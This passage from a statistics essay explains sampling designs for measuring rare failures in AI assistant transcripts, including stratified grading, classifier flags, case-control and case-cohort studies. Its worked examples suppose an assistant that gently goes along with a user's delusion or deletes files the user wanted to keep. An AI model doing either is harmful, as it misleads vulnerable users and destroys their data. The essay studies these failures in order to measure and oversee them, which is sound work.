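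The limit of 5 applies when the developer uses only the flag, and using the exact scores can raise it. If, as supposed earlier, half of the 20 missed failures are among the 10,000 unflagged transcripts with scores nearest the threshold, these transcripts can form a third stratum. Neyman allocation then gives that stratum 11% of the gradings, and the gain rises to 5.7. The limit rises to 10, because only a tenth of all failures remain in the large stratum of other unflagged transcripts. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, found the same pattern in simulated health records. Allocating reviews by risk score made estimates more precise when the missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups, but helped little when the score was only weakly related to the missed cases.

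The standard error also doesn't show how the estimate would vary from one study to the next. If the developer repeated the study many times, graders would find a failure among the 876 unflagged transcripts in only about one study in 29. In the other 28, the developer would estimate roughly 80 failures in the arm, give or take the error from the flagged sample. In the one study where graders found an unflagged failure, it would count as 568 failures and raise the estimate to about 650. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would average out to the correct 100 over many studies, but any single study would be unlikely to come close.

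The usual formula would also understate the standard error. If graders find no unflagged failures, the formula treats the unflagged stratum as having no variance and gives a standard error of about 40 instead of 114. In Liu's simulated samples of 1,000 videos, the standard error was on average 40% too small when a sample contained no violations from the low-risk group. Sampling by risk makes this problem worse because it takes fewer items from the groups where violations are hardest to find.

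To get the off arm's standard error down to 20 failures, graders would have to read all 2,580 flagged transcripts and about 23,700 unflagged ones. That is roughly a quarter of the 100,000 readings that random sampling would need, but 13 times the developer's budget for both arms. Tang and colleagues recommend much the same design, reviewing every flagged chart and a random sample of the rest. It suits their example, an algorithm for detecting the return of breast cancer, because there were only 3,336 patients. Reading 125 to 175 unflagged charts for each outcome covered around one in twenty of them, while the same share of the off arm's unflagged transcripts would be about 25,000.

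Epidemiologists had already noticed that screening may save little when the goal is to estimate prevalence, the share of a population with a disease. McNamee (2004) wrote in *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* that two-phase designs are "not necessarily justified on efficiency grounds". They might still be worthwhile if investigators also wanted to find cases for a later study.

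Reported gains from practice are also modest. YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in its samples, but its confidence intervals narrowed by only a little over 30%, which means the variance fell by about half. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to exam-style tests of language models and reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. It replaced each stratum's unknown standard deviation with a guess based on how consistently a smaller model answered the questions, plus 0.75. Since the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is never above 0.5, this keeps the intended sampling rates of any two strata within a factor of 1.7 of each other. Such caution makes sense for exams, where wrong answers are fairly common, but it would keep the sampling rates far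 too similar for failures that affect one transcript in 5,000.

### Grading only the flagged transcripts

The developer mainly wants to know how much the feature raises the failure rate, and it can estimate the ratio of the two arms' failure rates without knowing either rate. Suppose it uses its whole grading budget on flagged transcripts, choosing 1,000 at random from each arm.

Graders can expect to confirm about 31 failures with the feature off and 60 with it on. Scaling these counts up to all the flagged transcripts in each arm gives 80 and 160. The arms have equal numbers of transcripts, so the estimated risk ratio is 160 ÷ 80, or 2.0. These counts leave out the 20 and 40 failures that the classifier didn't flag, but this doesn't change the ratio because the classifier misses the same fraction of failures in each arm.

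The confidence interval depends mainly on the two counts of confirmed failures. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately 1/31 + 1/60, or 0.049, so its standard error is 0.22. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × 0.22, or 1.54, gives an approximate 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. The developer could conclude that the feature makes failures more common, but the increase could be anywhere from about a third to a tripling. A more accurate interval would be somewhat wider, because some users account for several failures.

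Under Neyman's split, the same 2,000 gradings would include only about 124 flagged transcripts per arm, with roughly four confirmed failures with the feature off and seven with it on. The interval for the ratio of failure rates would then run from about 0.6 to 7. Graders would need to read 155,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 31 failures in the off arm. If the developer doesn't need to estimate the absolute rate, the classifier reduces the number of transcripts to grade by far more than a factor of five.

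Reading every flagged transcript would take 5,239 gradings and narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 2.6. The interval could not get much narrower with this classifier, because the off arm has only 80 flagged failures, and a second batch of half a million conversations would contain a slightly different number. The best split of gradings between the arms gives the off arm 58%, since its failures are harder to find, but this lowers the variance by less than 3%.

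If the scores separate likely failures from unlikely ones among the flags, the developer can use Neyman allocation there too. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring flags in the off arm contain 60 of its 80 flagged failures. Graders should then read about 445 of those 500 and 555 of the other 2,080. That would halve the part of the variance that comes from not reading every flag.

The ratio is right only if two conditions hold. The classifier must have the same sensitivity in both arms, which needs testing. If it caught 80% of failures with the feature off but only 60% with it on, the on arm would have 120 flagged failures and the ratio would be 1.5. Graders must also mistake almost no harmless transcripts for failures, because well over 900 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts they read in each arm will be harmless.

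Trials of medical screening tests use the same ratio to compare the tests' sensitivity. Investigators randomly assign people to one of two tests, then give the definitive examination only to those who test positive. Randomisation makes the disease equally common in both groups, so if one test leads to more confirmed cases, investigators attribute the difference to its sensitivity. Because one ratio can't measure both sensitivity and the failure rate, the developer assumes equal sensitivity and attributes the difference to the failure rate.

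*Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* points out that even the randomised version can go wrong, because people know which test they have been offered. More of them may turn up for one test than the other, and turning up may be related to having the disease. Users who move sensitive conversations into temporary chats could distort the developer's comparison in a similar way.

Unfinished grading can also cause problems. *Comparing two prevalence rates in a two-phase design study* (Hui, Zhou and colleagues, 1999) dealt with psychiatric surveys in which some people selected for a full diagnosis refused it or could not be assessed. With transcripts, some may go ungraded because graders run out of time. Liu warns that if reviewers start with the highest-scoring transcripts, those left over will mostly have low scores, and dividing by the number reviewed can then bias the estimate.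 If graders read each stratum in random order, the transcripts they finish are still a random sample of that stratum.

Flagged-only grading also underestimates the risk difference. It estimates 16 flagged failures per 100,000 conversations with the feature off and 32 with it on, a difference of 16 instead of the true 20. The developer can report this as the increase in failures that the classifier can detect, but should label it that way, because estimating the full difference requires knowing the classifier's sensitivity.

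### What a check of the unflagged transcripts can show

A cautious developer might set aside some gradings to check the unflagged transcripts. Suppose graders read 1,000 of them, chosen at random from one arm, and find no failures. If the true failure rate among that arm's unflagged transcripts were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the check rules out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. In general, when a random sample of n contains no events, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

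At a rate of 0.3%, 497,420 transcripts would contain about 1,500 missed failures, 15 times the true number of failures in the off arm. If the classifier had missed 1,500 and flagged 80, its sensitivity would be 5%. Clean checks in both arms would also barely narrow down the ratio, which could be anywhere from about 0.1, if all 1,500 possible misses were in the off arm, to about 20, if they were all in the on arm.

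This is easy to overlook because similar checks work well in ordinary chart reviews. Liu, Bustamante and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record data*, checked an algorithm for identifying normal colonoscopies by reviewing 100 records it had classed as normal and 100 it had classed as abnormal. In each group, 97 were correct. The algorithm had classed 45% of all records as normal, so its estimated sensitivity was 96%. In the off arm, 99.7% of unflagged transcripts could be classed correctly and sensitivity could still be only 5%. Sensitivity depends on the number of misses relative to catches, and 0.3% of half a million transcripts is about 1,500 misses, compared with 80 catches.

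To show that the classifier catches at least half of the failures in the off arm, the developer would have to rule out more than 80 misses. By the rule of three, graders would have to grade about 18,700 unflagged transcripts and find no failures. But the classifier actually misses 20 failures, so graders would have about an even chance of finding at least one, and the sample would then fail to rule out more than 80 misses.

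A small random check can still catch a large defect, such as a common kind of failure that the classifier doesn't recognise. If one unflagged transcript in 100 were a failure, reading 1,000 at random would almost certainly turn up at least one. For subtler problems, graders learn more by reading transcripts near the threshold. If they find no failures in 500 of the 10,000 transcripts just below it, the rule of three limits the misses in that group to about 60. This result doesn't limit the misses among the other 487,420 transcripts, so the developer has to make an assumption about those or read many more of them.

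The developer can check transcripts just below the threshold without losing much precision. If 200 gradings per arm move there from the flagged transcripts, the interval for the risk ratio widens only from 1.3–3.1 to about 1.2–3.2.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

With strata, a transcript that barely passed the threshold has the same chance of selection as one with the highest possible score. A developer can instead let each transcript's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe a system that does this at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. To calculate an item's weight, the system raises its score to some power, adds a small constant, and multiplies the result by the item's number of views. A developer that counts conversations rather than views could leave out the views.

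The exponent controls how strongly sampling favours high scores. With an exponent of zero, the score has no effect. At one, an item scoring 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as one scoring 0.1. At four, it is about 6,500 times as likely. The small constant keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, even if its score is close to zero.

To draw the sample, the system gives each item a random number between 0 and 1, takes the negative of its logarithm and divides that by the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, as many as the day's budget allows. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they enter the sample more often. The system then uses the cut-off to calculate each item's approximate inclusion probability, and uses those probabilities to correct the estimate.

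In production, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest doesn't publish how much its confidence intervals changed, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them violations. Each run sampled 10,000 items.

| Exponent | Share of violations in the sample | Width of the confidence interval |
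|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | (not given) | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

The widths are relative to the width at an exponent of one. Raising the exponent from zero to one narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to four made the interval 2.9 times wider than at one, even though a fifth of the sampled items were now violations. At an exponent of four, low-scoring violations almost never enter the sample, and those that do get enormous weights. By a standard formula for the effect of unequal weights, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones. A team that judged its sampling by the number of failures found would choose the exponent that gives the widest interval.

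Pinterest uses an exponent of one in production, whereas YouTube's square-root rule seems to imply one half. The two can be reconciled because the square-root rule applies to the true probability of a violation, which often differs from a classifier's score. Liu notes that engineers tend to train classifiers on data with extra violations, which distorts the scores. In Pinterest's simulated data, the probability of a violation climbs so steeply with the score that even its square root rises faster than the score does. A developer should therefore use past gradings to estimate how often transcripts at each score are failures, and choose the exponent accordingly. Dobi and colleagues suggest trying zero and one for a few days, then raising the exponent only as far as needed to find enough violations.

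The classifier can also get worse after the developer has chosen an exponent. When Pinterest's team made the simulated scores less informative, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by 27% for moderate deterioration and 63% for severe. The weights protect against bias because they come from the sampling probabilities, which the team knows even when the scores are poor.

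A floor barely above zero protects against bias but allows huge weights. YouTube uses a stronger floor, called *defensive importance sampling*, which draws a fixed share of the sample, typically 10% to 50%, without regard to the score and the rest according to the score. With a 10% share, no item can count for more than ten times what it would in a purely random sample. In a random sample of 1,000 from the off arm, each graded transcript would count as 500, so with this floor none could count for more than 5,000. An unflagged failure with that weight would still badly distort the estimate, so no floor can make an absolute rate reliable on a small grading budget.

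For a budget of 2,000, a few strata are probably safer than continuous weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that methods with a separate weight for each test question did no better than random sampling, because the smaller model's uncertainty was often a poor guide to the larger model's. In a simulation of disease surveillance, *From case counts to probability sampling*, stratified random sampling was the most efficient design, while designs with finely tuned selection probabilities were "highly sensitive to their assumptions". YouTube's experience also favours coarse strata, partly because fewer videos change stratum when engineers retrain the classifier. Liu cites textbook advice to use no more than about five to ten strata.

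Pinterest can use a finer design because language models make its labels cheap. Its typical budgets are 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in how common violations are. A developer relying on psychiatrists can't grade that many transcripts.

### Finding more cases in health records

Medical researchers also often use an easy-to-obtain signal to select examples for training a classifier. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records data*, call this signal a *surrogate*. In their example, 10% of patients have a condition, and a surrogate such as a billing code has 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If reviewers read 250 charts with the code and 250 without, they can expect to find 134 cases, compared with 50 in a random sample of 500. They would need to read about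 1,340 randomly chosen charts to find 134 cases.

Tan and Heagerty show that for this purpose, specificity matters more than sensitivity. A surrogate that rarely flags healthy patients fills the sample with cases, even if it misses most of them. Sensitivity matters more for estimating a failure rate, because missed failures cause most of the uncertainty. In their example, those 500 charts contain 2.7 times as many cases as 500 random charts, but the estimated share of patients with the condition would have about 18% higher variance. This is because half the charts come from the 8.5% of patients who have the code, which leaves too few for everyone else.

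Their simulations support the same conclusion. At a prevalence of 5%, training a classifier to a given accuracy took 3,000 randomly sampled charts, 1,500 charts when half had the code, and 1,000 when three quarters did. But when they used such samples to measure a classifier's accuracy, the half-and-half design was only about as precise as random sampling, and the three-quarters design was noticeably less precise. A sample chosen to give a developer failures for retraining its classifier may therefore be a poor one for measurement.

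Other studies of health records make choices that suit only their own settings. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (2026) includes every patient with a positive surrogate and samples the rest at varying rates. It assumes that a positive surrogate is always right, but here 97% of the off arm's flags are false alarms. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) looked for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in 1,028 medical visits. It selected 80 visits from the tenth with the highest predicted probabilities, 80 from the tenth with the lowest and 40 from the middle. Reading most of the lowest tenth may help show what a non-case looks like, but Neyman's rule would put few gradings there.

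Work on associations is closer to the developer's problem because it also compares outcomes between groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) places Yin and colleagues in this research on efficient ways to review charts when an algorithm has given every patient a provisional diagnosis that is often wrong.

A highly specific signal can also change which cases reviewers see. When Tan and Heagerty applied their method to spinal fractures, they flagged patients with at least one relevant diagnostic code. Requiring two codes would have reduced false alarms further, but they feared it would select mostly long-standing fractures and miss recent ones. They suggest sampling separately from patients with no codes, one code, and two or more. In transcripts, blatant failures, such as a reply that openly endorses a delusion, may score highest, while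 a reply that gently goes along with one may score just above the threshold. If memory mainly increases the gentle kind, a developer that grades only the highest-scoring transcripts could miss the feature's effect, so it should sample from the whole range of flagged scores.

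## Selecting transcripts when the costly measurement is a possible cause

Software can find some failures. Suppose an AI assistant that manages people's files sometimes deletes one its owner wanted to keep. The tool logs, which record what the assistant does in other software, show each deletion that the user reversed within an hour, so the developer can list these failures without paying anyone to read transcripts. The logs don't show why the failures happened, but the assistant may have relied on a stored memory, such as an old remark that the user had finished with a project. Software can record which memories the assistant loaded, but a reader has to judge whether the assistant relied on one.

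Case-control studies suit this situation, where the outcome is known but a possible cause is costly to measure. If the log is accurate, the developer no longer has to search hundreds of thousands of unflagged transcripts for missed failures.

### A case-control study of memory use

Suppose the developer has 1,000,000 transcripts from users with memory switched on, and the logs record a failure in 300 of them. Readers grade all 300 and another 600 chosen at random from the other 999,700.

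| | Failures | Sampled non-failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drew on memory | 120 | 150 |
| Did not | 180 | 450 |
| Total graded | 300 | 600 |

The odds ratio is (120/180) ÷ (150/450), or 2.0. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/120 + 1/180 + 1/150 + 1/450, which is 0.151, so the 95% interval is about 1.5 to 2.7. If readers graded all million transcripts, the interval would narrow only to about 1.6 to 2.5, because there would still be only 300 failures. A random sample of 900 transcripts would probably contain no failures at all.

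A third of the graded transcripts are failures, compared with 0.03% of all transcripts, but this doesn't distort the odds ratio. A quarter of the sampled non-failures drew on memory, so about 249,925 of the non-failures in the logs did. Among transcripts that drew on memory, the odds of failure are 120 to 249,925 in the logs and 120 to 150 in the sample. Among the rest, they are 180 to 749,775 in the logs and 180 to 450 in the sample. Sampling multiplied both odds by about 1,666, so their ratio is still 2.0.

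That multiplier is the fraction of failures graded (all of them) divided by the fraction of non-failures graded (0.06%). *Logistic regression*, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, writes the log odds of failure as α + βx, where x is 1 if the transcript drew on memory and 0 if it didn't. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* shows that sampling on the outcome adds the logarithm of the multiplier to α and does not change β, the log odds ratio. *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) gives a detailed proof that, without further assumptions, no method can be more precise than ordinary logistic regression on large samples of this kind.

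Because the developer knows the multiplier, it can also recover the absolute rates, which are about 48 failures per 100,000 transcripts that drew on memory and 24 per 100,000 that didn't.

This works only if a non-failure's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether it drew on memory. Suppose the team saved money by taking its 600 non-failures from short conversations, and only 90 of those drew on memory. The odds ratio would be (120/180) ÷ (90/510), or 3.8, even though the assistant would fail no more often.

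Readers also have to ask the same question about failures and non-failures. If they ask whether the answer that deleted the file drew on memory in the failures, but whether any answer drew on memory in the non-failures, the two groups can't be compared. The team could instead have readers judge one deletion in every transcript, and choose its non-failures from conversations where the assistant deleted something and the user didn't complain.

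### How many non-failures to grade

Since the developer has only 300 failures, the only way to make the estimate more precise is to grade more non-failures, and each extra one helps less than the last. If memory has no effect, 300 failures and 300 non-failures contribute equally to the variance of the log odds ratio. Grading *k* non-failures per failure divides the non-failures' contribution by *k*, so the total variance is proportional to 1 + 1/*k*, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. The *efficiency*, the smallest achievable variance divided by the actual variance, is therefore *k*/(*k* + 1).

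| Non-failures per failure | Transcripts graded | *k*/(*k* + 1) | Efficiency in the example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 50% | 44% | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 2 | 900 | 67% | 61% | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 80% | 76% | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 91% | 89% | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The rule slightly overstates how much each non-failure contributes here because memory does have an effect. A group provides the most information about the odds ratio when half its members drew on memory, and the failures (40%) are closer to half than the non-failures (25%). Going from four non-failures per failure to ten still requires 1,800 more gradings and barely narrows the interval.

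If failures are plentiful and gradings are scarce, the best split between failures and non-failures is close to one to one. Lumley and Chen derive this from Neyman allocation using how much each record can move the estimate, which statisticians call its *influence function*. If one transcript in 3,000 is a failure, a typical non-failure moves the estimate about 1/3,000 as much as a typical failure. But there are about 3,000 times as many non-failures, so the two groups should get equal numbers of gradings.

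### White's balanced design

A random sample of non-failures works poorly when the suspected cause is also rare, because few of the sampled non-failures will have it. *An Introduction to Epidemiologic and Statistical Methods Useful in Environmental Epidemiology* describes the planning of a study of childhood asthma and traffic. With 3% of infants living near a busy road, the study would have needed 1,684 cases and twice as many controls for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5.

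White's two-stage design deals with this by sampling on both the outcome and an easily measured covariate. In the *balanced* version, investigators sample equal numbers from each combination of outcome and covariate. If a combination has too few members, they take all of them and spread the remaining measurements over the other combinations.

Now suppose that 10% of the million transcripts come from users who chose to turn memory on. The log shows who they are and which transcripts failed.

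| | Failures | Non-failures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 60 | 99,940 |
| Memory off | 240 | 899,760 |

The odds ratio from these totals is 2.25. But people who turn memory on may also give vaguer instructions, and vague instructions could lead to deletions with or without memory. Only a reader can judge whether an instruction was vague, so the developer has readers grade 60 transcripts from each of the four cells, 240 in all. They find the following.

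| 60 graded from each group | Vague instruction | Clear instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, memory on | 48 | 12 |
| Failures, memory off | 30 | 30 |
| Non-failures, memory on | 30 | 30 |
| Non-failures, memory off | 12 | 48 |

If an analyst ignored the sampling, memory would appear to prevent failures. The odds ratio for memory is (48/30) ÷ (30/12), or 0.64, among vague instructions, and (12/30) ÷ (30/48), also 0.64, among clear ones. This happens because the team chose equal numbers of transcripts with memory on and off, among both failures and non-failures, so the sample lost the association between memory and failure that was present in the logs.

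To put it back, write f1x for the fraction of failures graded at covariate value x, and f0x for the fraction of non-failures graded there. Here x is 1 with memory on and 0 with it off, and z is 1 for a vague instruction and 0 for a clear one. In the whole log, the model for the log odds of failure is α + βx + γz. Grading keeps a fraction f1x of the failures and a fraction f0x of the non-failures, so it multiplies the odds at x by f1x/f0x. Among the graded transcripts, the log odds are therefore

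α + βx + γz + log(f1x/f0x).

The analyst adds the last term to the regression as an *offset*, a term whose coefficient the software fixes at 1 instead of estimating. In an ordinary case-control sample, the fractions are the same at every x, so the offset is a constant and only changes α. In the balanced sample, the offset differs between the arms. With memory on, readers graded all 60 failures and 60 of 99,940 non-failures, which multiplies the odds of failure in the sample by 1,666. With memory off, they graded a quarter of the failures and 60 of 899,760 non-failures, which multiplies the odds by 3,749. The corrected odds ratio is 0.64 × 3,749 ÷ 1,666, or 1.44. Memory raises the odds of failure, but by much less than the odds ratio of 2.25 in the raw totals, because vague instructions explain part of the difference.

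The odds ratio for vague instructions needs no correction. It is 4 in both arms of the graded sample and in the whole log, because the sampling fractions don't depend on vagueness.

Cain and Breslow show the same reversal in real data. From their records of bypass operations, they sampled 50 men and 50 women who had died and 50 of each who had survived. Without the offset, the log odds ratio for female sex was −0.06, which would mean women were at no extra risk. With the offset, it was 0.72 (an odds ratio of about 2.1), compared with 0.63 in the full records.

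The standard error also needs correcting, because ordinary software doesn't account for the ungraded transcripts. For each of the four cells, Cain and Breslow subtract 1/n − 1/N from the variance, where n is the number graded and N is the number in the log. In the deletion example, this reduces the variance of memory's log odds ratio from 0.085 to 0.040 and gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 1.0 to 2.1. Grading all million transcripts would give 1.1 to 1.9.

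Balancing adds little to this precision. Nearly all the gain comes from using the totals from the log, which require no extra grading. If readers instead graded 120 random failures and 120 random non-failures, the standard error would be 0.41 without the totals and 0.21 with them, compared with 0.20 for the balanced sample. The bypass data led to the same conclusion, with standard errors of 0.190 for the ordinary sample and 0.189 for the balanced one.

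Balancing helps more in other situations. *Logistic-Regression for 2-Stage Case-Control Data* (Breslow and Cain, 1988) calculated the large-sample efficiency of balancing relative to an ordinary case-control sample, for an exposure that 5% of the controls had and that doubled the odds of disease.

| What the study estimates | All cases, some controls | A small fraction of both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the cheap exposure | 0.98 to 1.34 | 0.71 to 4.35 |
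| Effect of the costly covariate | 0.74 to 0.93 | 0.68 to 1.47 |
| Interaction between them | 1.43 to 2.94 | 3.30 to 6.48 |

The ranges cover different strengths of confounding and different effects of the costly covariate. An *interaction* means that the effect of one variable depends on the other, for example if memory is dangerous only when instructions are vague. A developer could well want to know this, because the assistant could then be made to ask before acting on a vague instruction. Balanced sampling was always better for estimating an interaction, but the ordinary sample was usually somewhat better for estimating the costly covariate's own effect.

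The smallest cell still limits any sampling plan, because the example has only 60 failures with memory on and sampling can't create more. Wild and colleagues warn that two-phase designs have problems when investigators can't guarantee enough people in the rarest categories, and they propose screening new subjects until each category has enough. A developer with a steady flow of transcripts can easily do this by waiting for more to arrive.

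Sometimes readers can't grade every selected transcript, perhaps because users have deleted some. The offset should then use the fractions that readers actually graded. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* describes the same correction for studies in which some groups of controls are less willing to take part. The correction works only if, within each cell, the missing transcripts are as likely as the graded ones to involve the costly covariate. If users tend to delete conversations in which the assistant brought up an unwelcome memory, the offset can't correct for that.

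### One subcohort for several kinds of failure

The developer may have other failures in its logs, such as messages sent to the wrong person or meetings booked on the wrong day. Suppose there are five kinds of failure, each with 300 logged cases. If readers graded a new sample of 600 non-failures for each kind, they would grade 5 × 900, or 4,500 transcripts. In a case-cohort study, all five kinds would share a single subcohort of 600, so readers would grade 1,500 + 600, or 2,100 transcripts.

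This saving barely reduces the precision for any one kind of failure. A random 600 of the million transcripts would contain about 0.2 failures of a given kind on average, so the subcohort is practically the same as a sample of non-failures. If 120 of a kind's 300 failures drew on memory and 150 of the subcohort did, the estimate is again 2.0, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.7. If the developer instead used all 4,500 gradings, the subcohort could have 3,000 transcripts, ten per failure of each kind, and all five intervals would narrow to about 1.6 to 2.6.

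The five estimates share one source of error, the subcohort. If it happens to contain too few transcripts that drew on memory, all five odds ratios will be too high, so five significant results are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. But sharing the subcohort makes comparisons between kinds of failure more precise. The developer can check whether memory matters more for deletions than for misdirected messages by dividing one odds ratio by the other, which cancels out the subcohort's error. The margin of error on that ratio is a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 if each kind had its own 600 non-failures.

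For rare failures, pooling five separate control groups would work nearly as well. A subcohort also has the advantage that readers can grade it before anyone decides which failures to study. If a new kind of failure appears in the logs later, they need to grade only those failures, as long as they recorded the right covariates for the subcohort and the traffic hasn't changed.

The choice matters more when the failure is common. Suppose a quarter of all transcripts drew on memory, and the assistant asks a needless question in 40% of those and 20% of the rest. Of 250 sampled failures, 100 would have drawn on memory. If the comparison group is 600 random non-failures, 120 of them would have drawn on memory, and the odds ratio is (100/150) ÷ (120/480), or 2.67. If it is a subcohort of 600 drawn from all transcripts, 150 would have drawn on memory, and the same calculation gives (100/150) ÷ (150/450),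 or 2.0, which is the risk ratio. About 150 transcripts in that subcohort would be failures, and they have to stay in for the result to equal the risk ratio.

A purely random subcohort contains few examples of a rare covariate. *Performance of Two-Phase Designs for the Time-to-Event Outcome* includes a stratified version, in which investigators choose separate sampling fractions for the cases and controls in each group and weight people accordingly. The developer could use this stratified version to draw extra transcripts in which the software had loaded many memories.

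### What the best designs look like

Selecting equal numbers per cell is a rule of thumb. Statisticians have worked out how much a better plan could improve on it, and the answer depends on how the team will analyse the data. A *weighted* analysis uses the inclusion probabilities to correct for the sampling, as in the earlier examples. A *likelihood* analysis fits a model of how the data arose and were sampled. The offset is a simple example of this.

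For weighted analysis, Lumley and Chen apply Neyman allocation again, with the influence function in place of the yes-or-no outcome. Analysts often adjust the weights afterwards so that the sample matches known phase-one totals, a step called *raking*. Raking changes the best design in principle, but in related work Chen and Lumley found that for logistic regression the best designs with and without it are nearly the same. A team can therefore plan for an analysis without raking and still rake later.

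For likelihood analysis, Tao, Zeng and Lin (2020), in *Optimal Designs of Two-Phase Studies*, looked for the sampling plan that allows the most precise estimate any valid method could achieve. Their plans were substantially more efficient than existing ones. Han and colleagues point out that these plans are optimal only if the costly covariate has no effect, but Tao and colleagues report that the plans also work well for moderate effects.

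*Optimal Designs of Two-Phase Case-Control Studies for General Predictor Effects* removes that restriction, but its design requires knowing roughly how common the costly covariate is in each group, as well as how much it varies. For an analysis that uses only the graded records, each group of transcripts with the same cheap covariates gets either no gradings or enough for all its failures and at least as many non-failures. Groups in which the costly covariate varies more get more gradings per failure. Suppose that about half of personal conversations draw on memory but only 2% of coding conversations do. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so personal conversations would get about three and a half times as many gradings per failure. But with a small budget, the coding conversations would get none.

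Plans that skip whole groups make the weighted analysis impossible, because the skipped transcripts had no chance of selection. Breslow and Cain had already found that the theoretically optimal design for estimating the exposure's effect usually left at least one of their four cells empty. Cain and Breslow advised against ever using such a design, because an empty cell makes it impossible to test for an interaction.

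According to Lumley and Chen, whether the extra precision of a likelihood analysis is worth having depends on the covariate. If the only covariate is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an answer drew on memory, the weighted analysis of a case-control sample is already fully efficient. For a numerical covariate with a bell-shaped distribution, the weighted analysis is 100% efficient if there is no effect, but its efficiency drops to well below 50% if the effect is large. But a likelihood analysis can go wrong if its model is wrong, sometimes in ways that are hard to detect in the data.

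The balanced design is usually close enough to optimal. *Two-phase and family-based designs for next-generation sequencing studies* explains that the best sampling fractions depend on quantities that are unknown in advance, but that precision often changes little as the fractions change. Han and colleagues cite a 1999 comparison by Breslow and Chatterjee, in which sampling equal numbers from each combination of outcome and covariate did better than stratifying on either one alone. A team with no pilot data therefore has little reason to use a more complex design.

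It may have a reason if readers are recording several possible causes at once. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, compared ways of sharing one sample among several estimates. Dividing the budget among the estimates and allocating each part optimally for its estimate was more efficient than case-control sampling. Minimising the sum of the estimates' variances was usually better still. They also found that, with several estimates, the best designs with and without raking can differ substantially, so Chen and Lumley's reassuring result for a single estimate doesn't extend to this case.

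Lotspeich and Manschot (2026), in *Two-Phase Validation Sampling via Principal Components to Improve Efficiency in Multi-Model Estimation*, offer a simpler method for numerical covariates that have cheap but inaccurate measurements and are expensive to measure accurately. They combine the cheap measurements into the single score that captures the most variation among them, then take accurate measurements for the people with the highest and lowest scores. In simulations, this was more efficient across several models than random sampling or choosing extremes for a single model. A developer could apply the method to automatic ratings of memory use, vagueness and user distress, but would then have to use a model-based analysis because transcripts with middling scores would never be read.

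### Failures graded by severity

Logs sometimes show how bad a failure was. In the file example, they could show whether the user had to restore a single file or a whole folder. A plain case-control study treats every failure alike, so it doesn't use this information.

For outcomes with ordered grades, the usual choice is the *proportional odds model*, which assumes that a covariate has the same odds ratio wherever one draws the line between milder and worse grades. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (Nam, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) extended two-phase sampling to this model. Its simulated studies each had 1,500 people and four grades of outcome, from a mild grade with 75% of people to the worst grade with 10%. Each study's budget covered the expensive measurement for about 400 people.

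Their simplest design concentrated on the extremes, taking all 150 people with the worst outcome and 210 of the 1,125 with the mildest, but only 20 from each grade in between. A stratified version also balanced the sample on one covariate known for everyone. The most elaborate design used all such covariates to predict each person's outcome grade, then selected mostly people whose outcomes were much better or worse than predicted.

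The next table gives the efficiency of each design relative to a random sample with the standard analysis. A value of 1.5 means that random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many measurements for the same precision. All three columns use the same likelihood method.

| Cheap covariates that strongly predict the outcome | Extremes | Extremes, stratified | Furthest from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
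| None | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| One | 1.40 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| Two | 1.45 | 1.66 | 2.56 |

So sampling on surprise helps only if the predictions are good. Nam and colleagues also tried the designs on 1,351 patients from a trial of treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The costly covariate was a blood marker of inflammation, and the outcome was whether a patient had gone home, was in hospital or intensive care, or had died by day 14. They pretended that only 400 patients had the blood test. The confidence band around the estimated relationship was about a third narrower with the simplest design than with a random sample of 400, and 42% narrower with the stratified design.

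These gains would understate the benefit for rare failures, because a random sample of 400 transcripts would contain hardly any failures. A fairer comparison for the developer would be an ordinary case-control sample, which Nam and colleagues did not test.

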